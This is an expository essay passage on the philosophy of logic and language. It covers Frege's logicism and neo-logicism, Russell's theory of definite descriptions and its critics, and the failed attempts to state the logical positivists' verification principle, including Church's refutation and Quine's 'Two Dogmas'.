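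It is harder to prove that every number has a successor, since this means that the numbers never run out. Frege's solution was to count the numbers themselves. There is one number up to and including 0, two up to and including 1, and three up to and including 2. Frege proved by induction that, in general, the number of numbers up to and including *n* is the successor of *n*. The argument works only because he treated numbers as objects, which can themselves be counted.

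Hume's Principle, unlike Basic Law V, is consistent. Roy Cook gives a simple proof in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstractionism in Mathematics*. Suppose that the only objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. If exactly *n* of them fall under a concept, let its "number" be *n* + 1, and if infinitely many do, let it be 0. Two concepts then have the same "number" exactly when the things under them correspond one to one, as the principle requires. The proof takes the natural numbers for granted, so it would not reassure the few people who doubt that arithmetic is consistent.

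### Neo-logicism

Frege's theorem is a mathematical result, and nobody who knows the proof disputes it. It supports logicism only with further philosophical premises, which philosophers have argued about since Wright revived Frege's project in *Frege's Conception of Numbers as Objects* (1983). Wright and Bob Hale, the leading neo-logicists, hold that Hume's Principle explains what we mean by "number", and that we can therefore know the principle without relying on evidence or on intuition in Kant's sense. If they are right, and if second-order logic counts as logic, we can know arithmetic in the same way.

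They also argue that numbers exist. It is a logical truth that the planets correspond one to one with the planets. By Hume's Principle, the number of planets is therefore identical to the number of planets. "The number of planets" works as a name in this true sentence, and according to Wright, an expression that works as a name in a suitable true sentence refers to something. So the number of planets exists.

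A critic can reply that the argument gets too much out of a definition. It is hard to see why the knives matching the plates should imply, by meaning alone, that some further object exists. Hume's Principle also implies that there are infinitely many objects, which is a lot to learn from the meaning of a word. The logician George Boolos doubted for such reasons that the principle was analytic. Wright answered that even if we don't call it analytic, the principle explains a concept without presupposing much other knowledge, and that this would still be a result worth calling logicist.

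Hume's Principle also faces the "bad company" objection. Basic Law V has the same form, and the same reasoning would show that extensions exist, so neo-logicists have to explain why one principle is a good definition and the other is not. A good definition needs more than consistency. One consistent principle assigns every concept an object called its *nuisance*, and gives two concepts the same nuisance if and only if they differ over at most finitely many things. This principle can be true only if there are finitely many objects, because an infinite world would require more nuisances than there are objects. Hume's Principle is also consistent but can be true only if there are infinitely many objects, so the two principles cannot both be true.

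Wright replied that a good definition of an abstract object should have no consequences for anything else. The nuisance principle fails this test, since it implies that there are only finitely many zebras. Hume's Principle passes, since the infinitely many objects it requires are numbers. But in 2003 Alan Weir found pairs of principles that pass the test and still contradict each other, because they require infinite universes of different sizes. Neo-logicists have proposed stricter tests since then without agreeing on one. Øystein Linnebo avoids the problem by treating abstraction as a process in which each step introduces new objects. Even a version of Basic Law V is then consistent, though Linnebo's approach departs considerably from Wright and Hale's.

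Frege's own objection about Julius Caesar also returns. Frege first raised it against a different definition, as *Logicism in the 21st Century* (2005) notes, and quickly concluded that it also applied to principles like Hume's. Some philosophers answer that it doesn't matter which object is the number two, as long as it plays the right role among the numbers. Hale and Wright instead argue that Caesar is not a number, because things that belong to categories with different tests for identity cannot be identical. We use one-to-one correspondence to decide whether numbers are the same, and another kind of test to decide whether people are.

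This seems a sensible answer about Caesar, but it relies on a theory of categories that is not part of Hume's Principle. It is less clear what to say about abstract objects, such as whether zero is the empty set. Kit Fine suggested a rule under which zero is the empty set but the number one is not the set of any single thing. Philip Ebert and Cook object that it would be strange if some numbers were sets and others were not.

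Even a complete answer to these objections would leave open whether second-order logic is logic. Putnam mentions the charge that it is really set theory, and replies that even stating that a syllogism is valid takes second-order logic. *Logicisms and Gödel's Theorem* points out that no set of axioms and rules captures everything that follows in second-order logic. The truths of arithmetic may therefore all follow from Hume's Principle even if we can't prove them all from it. This is a bigger problem for the strong form of logicism, on which all the truths of arithmetic are logical truths, than for the weak form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logicism and Neologicism* (2013) defines as covering only the theorems. Arithmetic is also only part of mathematics, and neo-logicists have not found an acceptable principle from which to derive standard set theory.

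### Whether a tool can answer a philosophical question

In a 2020 survey, 11.8% of the roughly 600 philosophers who answered a question about the foundations of mathematics favored logicism. Structuralism, the view that mathematics is about structures and not about particular objects, had more support, at 21.2%, but no position came close to a majority. Frege's main question, whether arithmetic is analytic, remains open.

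His quantifiers, by contrast, are in every logic textbook. Philosophers who disagree about logic mostly disagree about other matters, such as whether every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists, for example, refuse to assume that it is, yet they use ∀ and ∃ (with a stricter account of what it takes to prove that something exists) and agree that ∃*y*∀*x* L*xy* implies ∀*x*∃*y* L*xy* but not the reverse. In another survey result, only 53.6% of philosophers favored classical logic, which descends from Frege's, while 26.4% favored a non-classical one. Non-classical logic had gained ground since 2009. Some respondents rejected the choice and wrote that more than one logic is correct.

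Adopting Frege's notation is not the same as answering a question, just as accountants' shared use of double-entry bookkeeping is not a discovery about wealth. But philosophers had also wanted to know why one of the sentences about students implies the other and not the reverse, and Frege's logic gives an answer that is true or false. The sentences differ in which quantifier comes first, and a world like Ann and Bob's proves that the difference matters. This answer assumes that the English sentences mean what the formulas mean. That is not quite exact, since a person who says "every student read some book" may have a particular book in mind, and linguists still argue about how English expresses the difference. Still, hardly anyone denies that there are two meanings, or that the formulas separate them, so Heck's claim that the problem is solved in outline seems right.

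Philosophers can accept this much without accepting Frege's view of what logic is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* explains that he thought the laws of logic were the most general truths about the world, while logicians today more often study relations between sentences. Frege seems to have expected his notation to be useful beyond arithmetic, since he suggested in the preface of 1879 that philosophers could use it to expose illusions that arise from ordinary language. Russell did so with the word "the" in 1905.

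## Russell's theory of definite descriptions

A *definite description* is a phrase such as "the author of *Waverley*" or "the present King of France". In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) argued that such phrases do not stand for a thing that the sentence is about, as names do, although they can appear wherever a name can. He thought that logicians should test their theories on puzzles much as physicists test theirs by experiment, and he set three puzzles for any theory of such phrases.

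One puzzle concerns truths about what does not exist. "The present King of France does not exist" is true. But if the phrase stands for someone, the sentence ought to be false, and if it stands for nothing, it is hard to see what the sentence is about. (Russell's own example was "the difference between A and B", where A and B do not differ.)

The second is about substitution. Walter Scott published his novel *Waverley* anonymously, and George IV wanted to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was the author. If *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*, so we should be able to replace "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott". It follows that George IV wanted to know whether Scott was Scott, which he surely did not.

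The last puzzle comes from the law of excluded middle, by which either a statement or its denial is true. So either the present King of France is bald or he is not. Yet he would not appear on a list of all the bald things, or on a list of all the things that are not bald.

Russell objected to two other theories. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that every such phrase stands for an object, though some of these objects lack being. Russell rejected this because it makes the round square both round and not round, which is a contradiction. Frege distinguished what a phrase means from what it stands for. This solves the puzzle about George IV, since "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" differ in meaning. But when a phrase fits nothing, Frege assigned it something to stand for, so "the King of France" would stand for the empty class. Russell called this artificial.

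### The analysis and the scope of "not"

Russell's solution was that a description has no meaning by itself, although every sentence that contains one does. "The present King of France is bald" makes three claims: at least one person is now King of France, at most one person is, and whoever is King of France is bald. If K*x* means that *x* is now King of France and B*x* that *x* is bald, we can write this with Frege's quantifiers:

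∃*x*(K*x* ∧ ∀*y*(K*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ B*x*)

The middle part means that anyone who is King of France is identical to *x*, so there is only one. No part of the formula stands for the king. The sentence therefore makes sense without him and it is false because the first of the three claims is false.

"The present King of France is not bald" now has two meanings, which differ in the *scope* of "not", that is, in how much of the sentence it governs:

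∃*x*(K*x* ∧ ∀*y*(K*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ ¬B*x*)

¬∃*x*(K*x* ∧ ∀*y*(K*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ B*x*)

On the first reading, "The present King of France is not bald" means that there is exactly one King of France and he is not bald, which is false. On the second, it means that it is not the case that there is exactly one King of France and that he is bald, which is true. Only the second reading is the negation of "The present King of France is bald", so the law of excluded middle holds. If France had exactly one king, the two readings would have the same truth value, which makes the ambiguity easy to overlook.

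The puzzle about existence has a similar answer. "The present King of France exists" means that exactly one person is now King of France, and we deny it by putting ¬ in front of the whole claim. We can therefore deny it without assuming that there is a king who lacks existence. Russell used the same idea against an old argument for God: the most perfect being has all perfections, existence is a perfection, so the most perfect being exists. On his analysis, the first premise already includes the claim that there is exactly one most perfect being, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

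George IV wished to know whether exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and Scott was that person. Written out this way, the sentence no longer contains a phrase that we could replace with "Scott". If we give the description wider scope, the sentence instead means that exactly one person wrote *Waverley*, and that George IV wished to know whether that person was Scott. This would be true if the king had seen Scott in the distance and asked, "Is that Scott?" Russell illustrated the ambiguity with a guest who told a touchy yacht owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is." The owner replied, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is."

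This last puzzle supports Russell less than the others do, because Frege could solve it too. Russell's solution also works only if at least one of the two expressions is a description. To explain how someone could wonder whether Cicero was Tully, he had to treat ordinary names as disguised descriptions, a view that Kripke later attacked.

### Why Ramsey called it a paradigm

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called the theory a "paradigm of philosophy". "Scott was bald" and "The author of *Waverley* was bald" have the same grammatical form. If Russell is right, they differ in *logical form*, the structure that determines what follows from a sentence. The first is about a particular man. The second is a general claim that exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and that whoever wrote it was bald, and it would still be meaningful if nobody had written the book. Philosophers had asked what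 kind of being the King of France had, because "the King of France" looks like a name. On Russell's analysis, the phrase is no more a name than "nobody" is, so there is no reason to ask what kind of being its bearer has.

No one disputes that Russell's formulas mean what he took them to mean and do not lead to the puzzles. But to conclude that he explained English sentences, we must also assume that those sentences mean what the formulas mean. The main objections are to this assumption.

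### Strawson on presupposition

On Russell's theory, "The present King of France is bald" *entails* that there is a king, so it is false if there is none. In 1950 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that someone who said this today would not be saying anything false, because there is no king for the remark to be about and so the question whether it is true does not arise. On his view the sentence *presupposes* that there is a king, and it is neither true nor false if there is none.

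The linguist Coppock (2022) points out that Strawson thought Russell was wrong about the nature of meaning as well as about the facts of this case. Russell had argued that since the sentence is meaningful without a king, its meaning can't depend on what the phrase stands for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson replied that a sentence is meaningful, roughly, because there are rules for using it. Such rules can exist even if a speaker who follows them on some occasion picks out nothing. This seems right, so Russell can't establish his theory just by pointing out that the sentence makes sense. He has to argue that the theory handles the evidence as a whole better than its rivals do.

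Russell replied to Strawson in 1957 with an imaginary country that bars from public office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. He wrote that an atheist who used Strawson's view to claim not to consider this false would be regarded as "a somewhat shifty character". But Strawson could agree that the atheist rejects the statement without considering it false, since we can reject a statement because of what it presupposes.

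The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004, revised 2022) covers the later dispute. Stephen Neale, who wrote a book-length defense of Russell in 1990, pointed to sentences that seem plainly false, such as "My mother is dating the present king of France." Other philosophers and linguists found that small changes to a sentence can affect whether people judge it false. Many people hesitate over "The present king of France read *Anna Karenina*" but are readier to call "The present king of France wrote *Anna Karenina*" false. Kai von Fintel and Stephen Yablo suggest that we imagine adding the king to our beliefs and then see whether the rest of the sentence conflicts with them. We believe that Tolstoy wrote *Anna Karenina*, but we have no beliefs that rule out a king of France having read it.

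Anders Schoubye replies that a judgment can change while the sentence stays the same. Most of us are unsure whether "The present king of France is sitting in a chair" is true or false. But it seems false when a guest at a party says it in reply to someone who has just said that all the royalty there are standing. Schoubye thinks that such judgments follow a system, and that the best explanation of them is that descriptions presuppose existence. These judgments are mostly those of theorists about sentences they invented. An experiment can test whether other speakers share them, but even a clear result would not by itself decide between Russell and Strawson, because a defender of Russell could say that people hesitate to call a sentence false when it is false for an unexpected reason.

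Longer sentences provide better evidence. Suppose Hans wants the ghost in his attic to be quiet. If the description has narrow scope, Russell's analysis implies that Hans wants there to be exactly one ghost in his attic. If it has wide scope, the analysis implies that there is a ghost. Both implications may be false. A parent who asks "Is my child making too much noise?" is not asking, even in part, whether they have a child. These examples count against Russell's account of where the claim of existence belongs, but they do not show that descriptions work like names. Schoubye argues that words such as "every" raise the same problem.

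### What speakers mean and what words mean

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that Russell and Strawson had both overlooked that the same definite description can be used in two ways. Suppose we find Smith horribly murdered and, with no idea who did it, say, "Smith's murderer is insane." We mean that whoever murdered Smith is insane. Donnellan calls this use *attributive*. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves strangely in court. If we say, "Smith's murderer is insane," and mean Jones, the use is *referential*. If Smith turns out to have killed himself, the first remark was about nobody, but the second was still about Jones, and Donnellan thinks it may even have been true.

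He gives a similar example with a question. A guest at a party sees an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass contains only water, the question has an answer. But suppose the head of a temperance society hears that someone is drinking a martini at its annual party and asks the same question. If the report is wrong, there is nobody to name.

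Kripke replied in 1977 that Russell's theory can allow for both uses if we separate what a speaker means from what the speaker's words mean. Suppose I see a man raking leaves in the distance and say, "Jones is really working up a sweat," but the man I take for Jones is Johnson. I have conveyed something about Johnson, but nobody would conclude that the name "Jones" sometimes means Johnson. Likewise, in the courtroom our words may mean that exactly one person murdered Smith and that this person is insane, while we mean to convey that Jones is insane. This also explains why we are inclined both to call the remark true and to call it false. Donnellan himself did not think the sentence had two meanings, and suggested that the difference lay in the speaker's intentions.

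Kripke's reply removes an objection to Russell without proving him right. Michael Devitt and Marga Reimer answer that people use descriptions to pick out particular things so regularly that this use has become part of what "the" means, which is not true of mistaking Johnson for Jones. The reply also doesn't help with some cases. Suppose a detective at the scene says, "Smith's murderer is insane," when a whole cult of insane people killed Smith. On Russell's analysis this is false, because there was more than one murderer, yet we are partly inclined to call it true. The detective meant that a single murderer was insane, so the difference between speaker's meaning and word meaning can't explain the inclination.

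### "The table" and the meaning of "the"

If I say that the table is covered with books, I do not mean that the world contains only one table, but Russell's analysis seems to imply that I do. Kripke thought that this problem of *incomplete descriptions*, which Strawson had raised, might be harder for Russell than Donnellan's cases.

Neale defends the theory by arguing that other quantifiers behave the same way. "Everyone came to the party" does not mean that the whole human race came, because the context limits who counts. If context can do that for "everyone", it can also limit the tables to those in the room. Neale adds that treating incomplete descriptions as names would not solve the problem. A detective who says "The murderer is insane" without knowing who did it is using an incomplete description but not referring to anyone.

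Appealing to context works well for "the table" but less well for "I put the book on the book." If the context supplies only one book, the sentence can't be true, because a book can't be on itself. If it supplies two, neither description fits exactly one thing. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó allow the context to change in the middle of a sentence. Critics ask what independent evidence there is that it does.

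Szabó and others have also proposed dropping the uniqueness requirement. On this view, "the" and "a" have the same literal meaning, and "the" merely signals that the thing is already familiar in the conversation. I have literally said, then, that I put a book on a book, and listeners work out which ones. The detective who blamed one murderer said something true (at least one murderer of Smith is insane) but meant something false. The view also fits a sentence like "The ambulance took me to the hospital", which nobody takes to imply that there is only one hospital.

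Barbara Abbott objects that if uniqueness were only suggested, a speaker could withdraw the suggestion. Yet "Russell was the author of *Principia Mathematica*; in fact there were two" sounds contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* replies that "Russell authored *Principia Mathematica*; in fact someone else did too" sounds no better, so the problem may come from the idea of authorship rather than from "the". Children don't learn the difference between "the" and "a" until around age nine. Researchers usually expect children to learn literal meanings early and how people use them in conversation later, so this is some evidence that the difference is not one of literal meaning. But it could also mean that the expectation is wrong.

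Other languages complicate matters further. Most Slavic and many Asian languages have no word for "the", while some languages have two definite articles, one for unique things and one for familiar things. Many linguists and philosophers now hold that speakers who use a definite description presuppose existence, uniqueness or both. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Paul Elbourne describes another possibility, that speakers both assert and presuppose them.

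There is still no agreed theory of definite descriptions. The encyclopedia entry *Definite Descriptions* (Kürbis 2026) presents Russell's account alongside Frege's, Rudolf Carnap's, and others based on *free logic*, which permits terms that refer to nothing. In a free logic, "the King of France" can be a genuine term even though there is no such king. So Russell did not have to break the phrase up, though doing so is one way to avoid supposing that it must stand for something.

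Russell's conclusion that a definite description can be meaningful without naming anything is close to settled, since Strawson and the free logicians accept it too. A few philosophers, such as Edward Zalta, still defend nonexistent objects, but they need a better reason than our ability to talk sensibly about the King of France. Russell's method of rewriting a sentence to find out what it commits us to is also standard, and even philosophers who reject his account of "the" use it regularly.

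The scope distinction is at least as secure, because sentences without "the" also require it. Kripke's example, "Hoover charged that the Berrigans plotted to kidnap a high American official," has three readings. There may be a particular official whom Hoover, the director of the FBI, accused them of plotting to kidnap. Hoover may have charged that they had a particular official in mind, without knowing which one. Or he may have charged that they meant to kidnap some official or other. Dividing uses into referential and non-referential allows only two readings, but scope accounts for all three, whatever "the" means in English.

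## The verification principle and the end of logical positivism

Russell had argued that some sentences do not mean what they seem to mean, and the logical positivists went further, claiming that many sentences of philosophy and theology do not mean anything. Their movement grew out of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who began meeting around Moritz Schlick in the early 1920s. A. J. Ayer, a recent Oxford graduate, sat in on the meetings in early 1933. His German was shaky, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he understood enough to pick up the basic doctrines. His *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) presented them to English readers.

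The *verification principle* is the claim that a sentence is literally meaningful only if it is analytic or experience could, in principle, count for or against it. The positivists counted all of logic and mathematics as analytic, and held that only analytic truths are necessary or knowable a priori. In 1936 nobody could check whether there were mountains on the far side of the moon, but Ayer counted the claim as meaningful because he knew what an observer there would have to see. He contrasted it with a remark he took at random from the metaphysician F. H. Bradley, that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". (The Absolute is, roughly, reality as a single whole.) Ayer could think of no observation that would help to decide whether Bradley was right.

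In a 1932 paper, reprinted in English in Ayer's *Logical Positivism* (1959), Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle imagined someone who says that some things are "teavy" and others are not, but that no observation could ever tell us which. The speaker may associate images and feelings with the word, Carnap wrote, but has asserted nothing. He thought "the Absolute" and "the thing in itself" were no better. Other pseudo-statements misuse ordinary words, as in Martin Heidegger's "the Nothing itself nothings". In modern notation, "Nothing is outside" becomes ¬∃*x*(*x* is outside). The formula contains no name for a thing called Nothing, so we can't go on to ask what Nothing does.

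If the principle is right, philosophers who argue over whether reality is one substance or many are arguing about nothing. The claim that a transcendent God exists and its denial would both be meaningless. Carnap held that judgments of value are meaningless too. Kant had also attacked metaphysics, on the ground that human minds can't know what lies beyond experience. The positivists objected instead that metaphysicians had not said anything that any mind could know.

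### Attempts to make the principle exact

The principle needs a definition of "testable". In the 1950 paper *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, Carl Hempel, who came from an allied group in Berlin, surveyed the attempts to give one. These attempts start from observation sentences, which say that a particular thing has or lacks some observable property.

On the strictest version of the verification principle, a sentence is testable if some finite, consistent set of observation sentences entails it. "All men are mortal" fails this test because we can observe only finitely many men, and other scientific laws fail for the same reason. Some positivists, including Schlick, responded that laws are an important kind of nonsense, but Ayer thought the word "important" was just a hedge.

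We could require instead that observations be able to refute the sentence. Laws then pass, but "There are unicorns" fails, since no finite search could prove that there are none. (Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other subjects, but did not claim that everything else was meaningless.) Both versions also count some sentences as meaningful and their denials as meaningless, although the denial of a true or false sentence must itself be true or false.

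It is also not enough to accept every sentence that observations could either prove or refute. Hempel's example was "For every substance there is some solvent." Observations can't prove this, because there may always be another substance, and they can't refute it, because an untried solvent may work. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, adds "Most ravens are black" and statements about electrons, which scientists believe because they explain observations, not because observations entail them.

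Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, concluded that no factual sentence can be conclusively verified. Even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endless predictions about the results of further tests, and we can't run them all. He replaced verification with confirmation, which comes in degrees. Ayer had also adopted a weaker requirement, that some possible experience be relevant to whether the sentence is true. Russell objected in a review that "Napoleon was unhappy in St. Helena" is meaningful even though we can't verify it. This objection seems stronger against the demand for conclusive verification than against Ayer's requirement, since letters and witnesses are relevant to whether Napoleon was unhappy.

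But "relevant" is vague, so Ayer gave a definition. A sentence is factual if, together with certain other premises, it entails an observation sentence that those premises do not entail by themselves. "Metals expand when heated" passes, because if we add that this bar is metal and that someone is heating it, we can deduce that the bar will expand.

Every sentence passes Ayer's test for meaning, which requires that a sentence, together with added premises, entail an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Take the sentence "The Absolute is lazy" and add the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white." Together they entail "This is white", which the added premise does not entail alone. We can do the same for any sentence *S* by adding "If *S*, then this is white." Ayer credited the point to Isaiah Berlin and admitted in the second edition of *Language, Truth and Logic*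 (1946) that his definition gave meaning to any statement.

The added premises cause the trouble, but a definition can't simply forbid them. As Hempel pointed out, the hypothesis that a rod-shaped organism causes tuberculosis does not imply that anyone will see rods through a microscope unless we add a theory of the microscope.

### Church's refutation

In 1946 Ayer restricted the premises that one may add. His new definition has two parts:

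- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with one or more observation statements it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone, and each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or already known on independent grounds to be indirectly verifiable.

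A non-analytic statement is then meaningful if and only if it is verifiable in one of these ways. This excludes Berlin's trick, since we may not use "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" as a premise unless we can first show that it is verifiable.

The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in a two-page review of *Language, Truth and Logic*, found a premise that we may use. Take three observation statements, none of which entails another, such as "It is raining" (O₁), "The cat is asleep" (O₂) and "The kettle is hot" (O₃). Let *S* be any statement at all, and consider the following formula, which we can call F:

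(¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬*S*)

If *S* is "The Absolute is lazy", F means that either it is not raining and the cat is asleep, or the kettle is hot and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. F is directly verifiable. Suppose that F is true and that it is raining. The rain rules out the first half of F, so the second half must be true, and the kettle is hot. "It is raining" does not entail this alone.
2. F and *S* together entail that the cat is asleep. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of F is false, so the first half must be true.
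3. Suppose that F alone does not entail that the cat is asleep. Then *S* is indirectly verifiable, because it yields an observation statement with the help of a single premise, F, which is directly verifiable.
4. Suppose instead that F alone does entail that the cat is asleep. An "or" statement entails only what both of its halves entail, so O₃ ∧ ¬*S* entails it too. In other words, ¬*S* together with "The kettle is hot" entails that the cat is asleep. "The kettle is hot" does not entail this alone, so ¬*S* is directly verifiable.

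So for any statement, either it or its denial counts as verifiable. "The Absolute is lazy" has no logical connection with kettles or cats, so only the third step applies, and the sentence counts as meaningful.

Ayer can't defend his test by objecting that a meaningless sentence entails nothing, and that Church therefore had no right to put "The Absolute is lazy" into a formula. The test decides whether a sentence is meaningful by considering what follows from it, so it would be useless if we had to know first that the sentence was meaningful. Hempel did accept a similar point in 1959 about two of his own earlier objections to the stricter criteria.

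Hempel had a simpler objection. If a sentence passes Ayer's test, it still passes when we add "and the Absolute is perfect", because everything that followed from the original sentence also follows from the longer one. He saw no point in looking for further definitions of this kind.

### Later repairs

In 1950 Hempel himself suggested that a sentence is meaningful if we can translate it into an *empiricist language*, whose vocabulary consists of logical words, words for observable properties, and words that we can define with these. This vocabulary would exclude "the Absolute", but it would also exclude many scientific words. Suppose we define "the object has a temperature of 100 degrees" as "if a thermometer touches the object, it reads 100". In standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so an object that no thermometer is touching would have a temperature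 of 100 degrees and, by the same kind of definition, also of 50.

Carnap's remedy was to say only that *if* a thermometer touches an object, then the object has a temperature of 100 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 100. This is only a partial definition, because it leaves open what it means for an object to have a temperature when no thermometer is touching it. Terms such as "electric field" are even further from observation, and seem to get their meaning from the whole theory in which they occur. By 1959 Hempel thought that significance belonged to systems of sentences and came in degrees, and he wrote that the idea of a sharp line between sense and nonsense had "lost its promise and fertility".

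Others went back to Ayer's approach. In 1986 Crispin Wright noticed that the deductions in Berlin's and Church's tricks would still be valid if we replaced *S*, "The Absolute is lazy", throughout with any other sentence. He therefore required, roughly, that for each non-logical expression in the premises, some replacement would make the deduction invalid. This blocks both tricks, but his definition had another flaw, which he repaired in 1989 in a paper subtitled "Another Puncture, Another Patch". In 2001 Byeong-uk Yi argued that the repaired version was still far too permissive.

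David Lewis, who was not a verificationist, suggested in 1988 that several principles about verifiability are plausible one at a time but together let everything in. For example, any statement *S* is logically equivalent to this one:

(*S* ∧ O) ∨ (*S* ∧ ¬O)

Any statement *S* is equivalent to "(*S* and *O*) or (*S* and ¬*O*)". The first half entails *O* and the second half entails ¬*O*, and both of these are observation statements. So if whatever entails an observation statement is verifiable, if joining verifiable statements with "or" produces another, and if equivalent statements are verifiable together, then *S* is verifiable. Anyone who wants a criterion has to give up one of these principles. Lewis also looked for a good sense in which a statement can be partly about observation. Such senses exist, but they don't give the positivists what they wanted. "The kettle is hot and the Absolute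 is lazy" is partly about something we can observe, but that doesn't make its second half verifiable.

Nobody has proved that a satisfactory criterion is impossible. But after so many failures, anyone who calls a sentence meaningless because it is untestable needs to explain what "untestable" means.

### Whether the principle fails its own test

A more familiar objection is that the verification principle is neither analytic nor testable, and so is meaningless if it is true. In 1959 Ayer considered whether the principle might be an empirical claim about how people use the word "meaning". It would then be testable, but apparently false, since people commonly call metaphysical remarks meaningful. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose early work had inspired the Circle, accepted a similar charge against his own book and compared its sentences to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing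 it. Ayer objected that the sentences can't state something true if they state nothing.

Carnap gave a better answer by expressing empiricism as "a proposal or requirement" about the language of science. He offered four versions of differing strictness, the most liberal of which requires every synthetic sentence to be confirmable to at least some degree. He thought scientists could choose among the four on practical grounds.

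Treating the verification principle as a proposal answers the charge of self-refutation, because a proposal does not have to meet the standard it sets for statements. But the positivists had claimed to discover a mistake in metaphysics, and a metaphysician who declines a proposal has not made one. Ayer more or less conceded this when he asked whether metaphysical statements are neither true nor false just because they differ from those of science and logic, and replied that this does not follow "unless one makes it follow".

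Hempel tried to show that the proposal was not arbitrary. He said it should agree with our judgments about clear cases and help us build a general theory of scientific knowledge. These standards are sensible, and they allow someone to argue for the proposal. But metaphysics is not a clear case, since people disagree about whether it makes sense. And someone who wants to know whether God exists may not care that the question has no place in a theory of science. So Carnap's reply saves the principle from contradiction, but only by making it a recommendation instead of a charge that metaphysics is meaningless. The reply also doesn't protect Ayer's definition from Church's objection, because the definition excludes nothing and so is useless even as a proposal.

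### Quine's "Two Dogmas"

Quine had been discussing the analytic-synthetic distinction with Carnap since the 1930s. According to Gutting, Quine at first thought of his doubts as "mere criticism". In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he made them part of a different view of knowledge. He attacked both the distinction itself and the assumption that each meaningful sentence has its own connection to experience, and the verification principle depends on both.

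Quine began with two examples. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic because it stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. "No bachelor is married" becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". That replacement is justified only if the two expressions are synonyms, so he asked what makes expressions synonymous.

Quine rejected several explanations of what makes a sentence analytic. A dictionary definition usually just reports that people already use two expressions as synonyms. Another proposal is that synonyms are expressions we can always exchange without making a true sentence false. But if every creature with a heart also has kidneys, we can exchange "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" in most sentences, though they differ in meaning. The exchange fails in a sentence such as "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", but Quine thought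 that "necessarily" makes sense here only if it means that the sentence is analytic, which is the idea he was trying to explain. Carnap had shown how to list the analytic sentences of an artificial language, and Quine replied that we can learn from such a list which sentences are labelled "analytic" without learning what the label means.

Quine rejected the alternative proposal that two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences would confirm them. The proposal requires each sentence to have its own confirming experiences, and Quine argued that we can only test sentences about the world together. In the 1840s astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's theory implied it should be. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet but found none,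 and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. In both cases astronomers could tell from the observations that something was wrong, but not what. Quine concluded that we can keep any sentence if we change enough of the others, and that we might have reason to give up any sentence, including a law of logic. If so, no sentence is true by meaning alone and safe from revision whatever we observe.

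The first part of this argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that if people who have learned the word "analytic" largely agree on how to apply it to new examples, they must be distinguishing something, even if they can't define it without using related words. Few important words would meet Quine's demand for a definition that avoids such related words. Grice and Strawson also pointed out that giving up a sentence may involve changing what it means. We wouldn't believe someone who told us that a three-year-old understands Russell's logic, but if they told us that a three-year-old is an adult, we would wonder what they meant by "adult".

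Quine later allowed that a sentence might count as analytic if everyone learns that it is true by learning its words. Gutting thinks "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" helped us understand the analytic-synthetic distinction but did not refute it.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62.5% of respondents accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction and 25.8% rejected it, so Quine's attack is not a settled result. However, the survey did not measure what respondents thought the distinction could explain. A philosopher can agree that "bachelor" means "unmarried man" and still doubt that meaning explains why mathematics is true, as the positivists needed it to.

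The point about testing has lasted better. Most philosophers of science accept that a hypothesis usually yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions. Ayer and Carnap had accepted this too, which is why their definitions mentioned other premises. It is less clear that every test is a test of the whole of science, since a chemist who gets a strange reading will suspect the thermometer long before arithmetic.

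### What ended the movement

The dates don't fit well with the claim that Church and Quine ended logical positivism. Carnap had given up verification for confirmation in 1936, thirteen years before Church's review. The Vienna Circle was breaking up by 1936 too. A student shot Schlick dead at the university that year, and the Nazis later drove most of the other members into exile. Ayer wrote in 1959 that the movement lost its cohesion with the war and the death of Neurath, its chief organizer. In Britain, philosophers turned to the ordinary use of words and treated the metaphysician "no longer as a criminal but as a patient".

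Recent historians have complicated the story further. In *How the Cold War Transformed Philosophy of Science* (2005), George Reisch argued that anticommunist pressure in the United States pushed the exiles and their followers to abandon their public and political aims, which left the subject more technical and isolated. Michael Friedman argued in *Reconsidering Logical Positivism* (1999) that critics had mistaken the movement's purpose, which was mainly to find a replacement for Kant's account of a priori knowledge after Einstein, not to rebuild science out of sensations.

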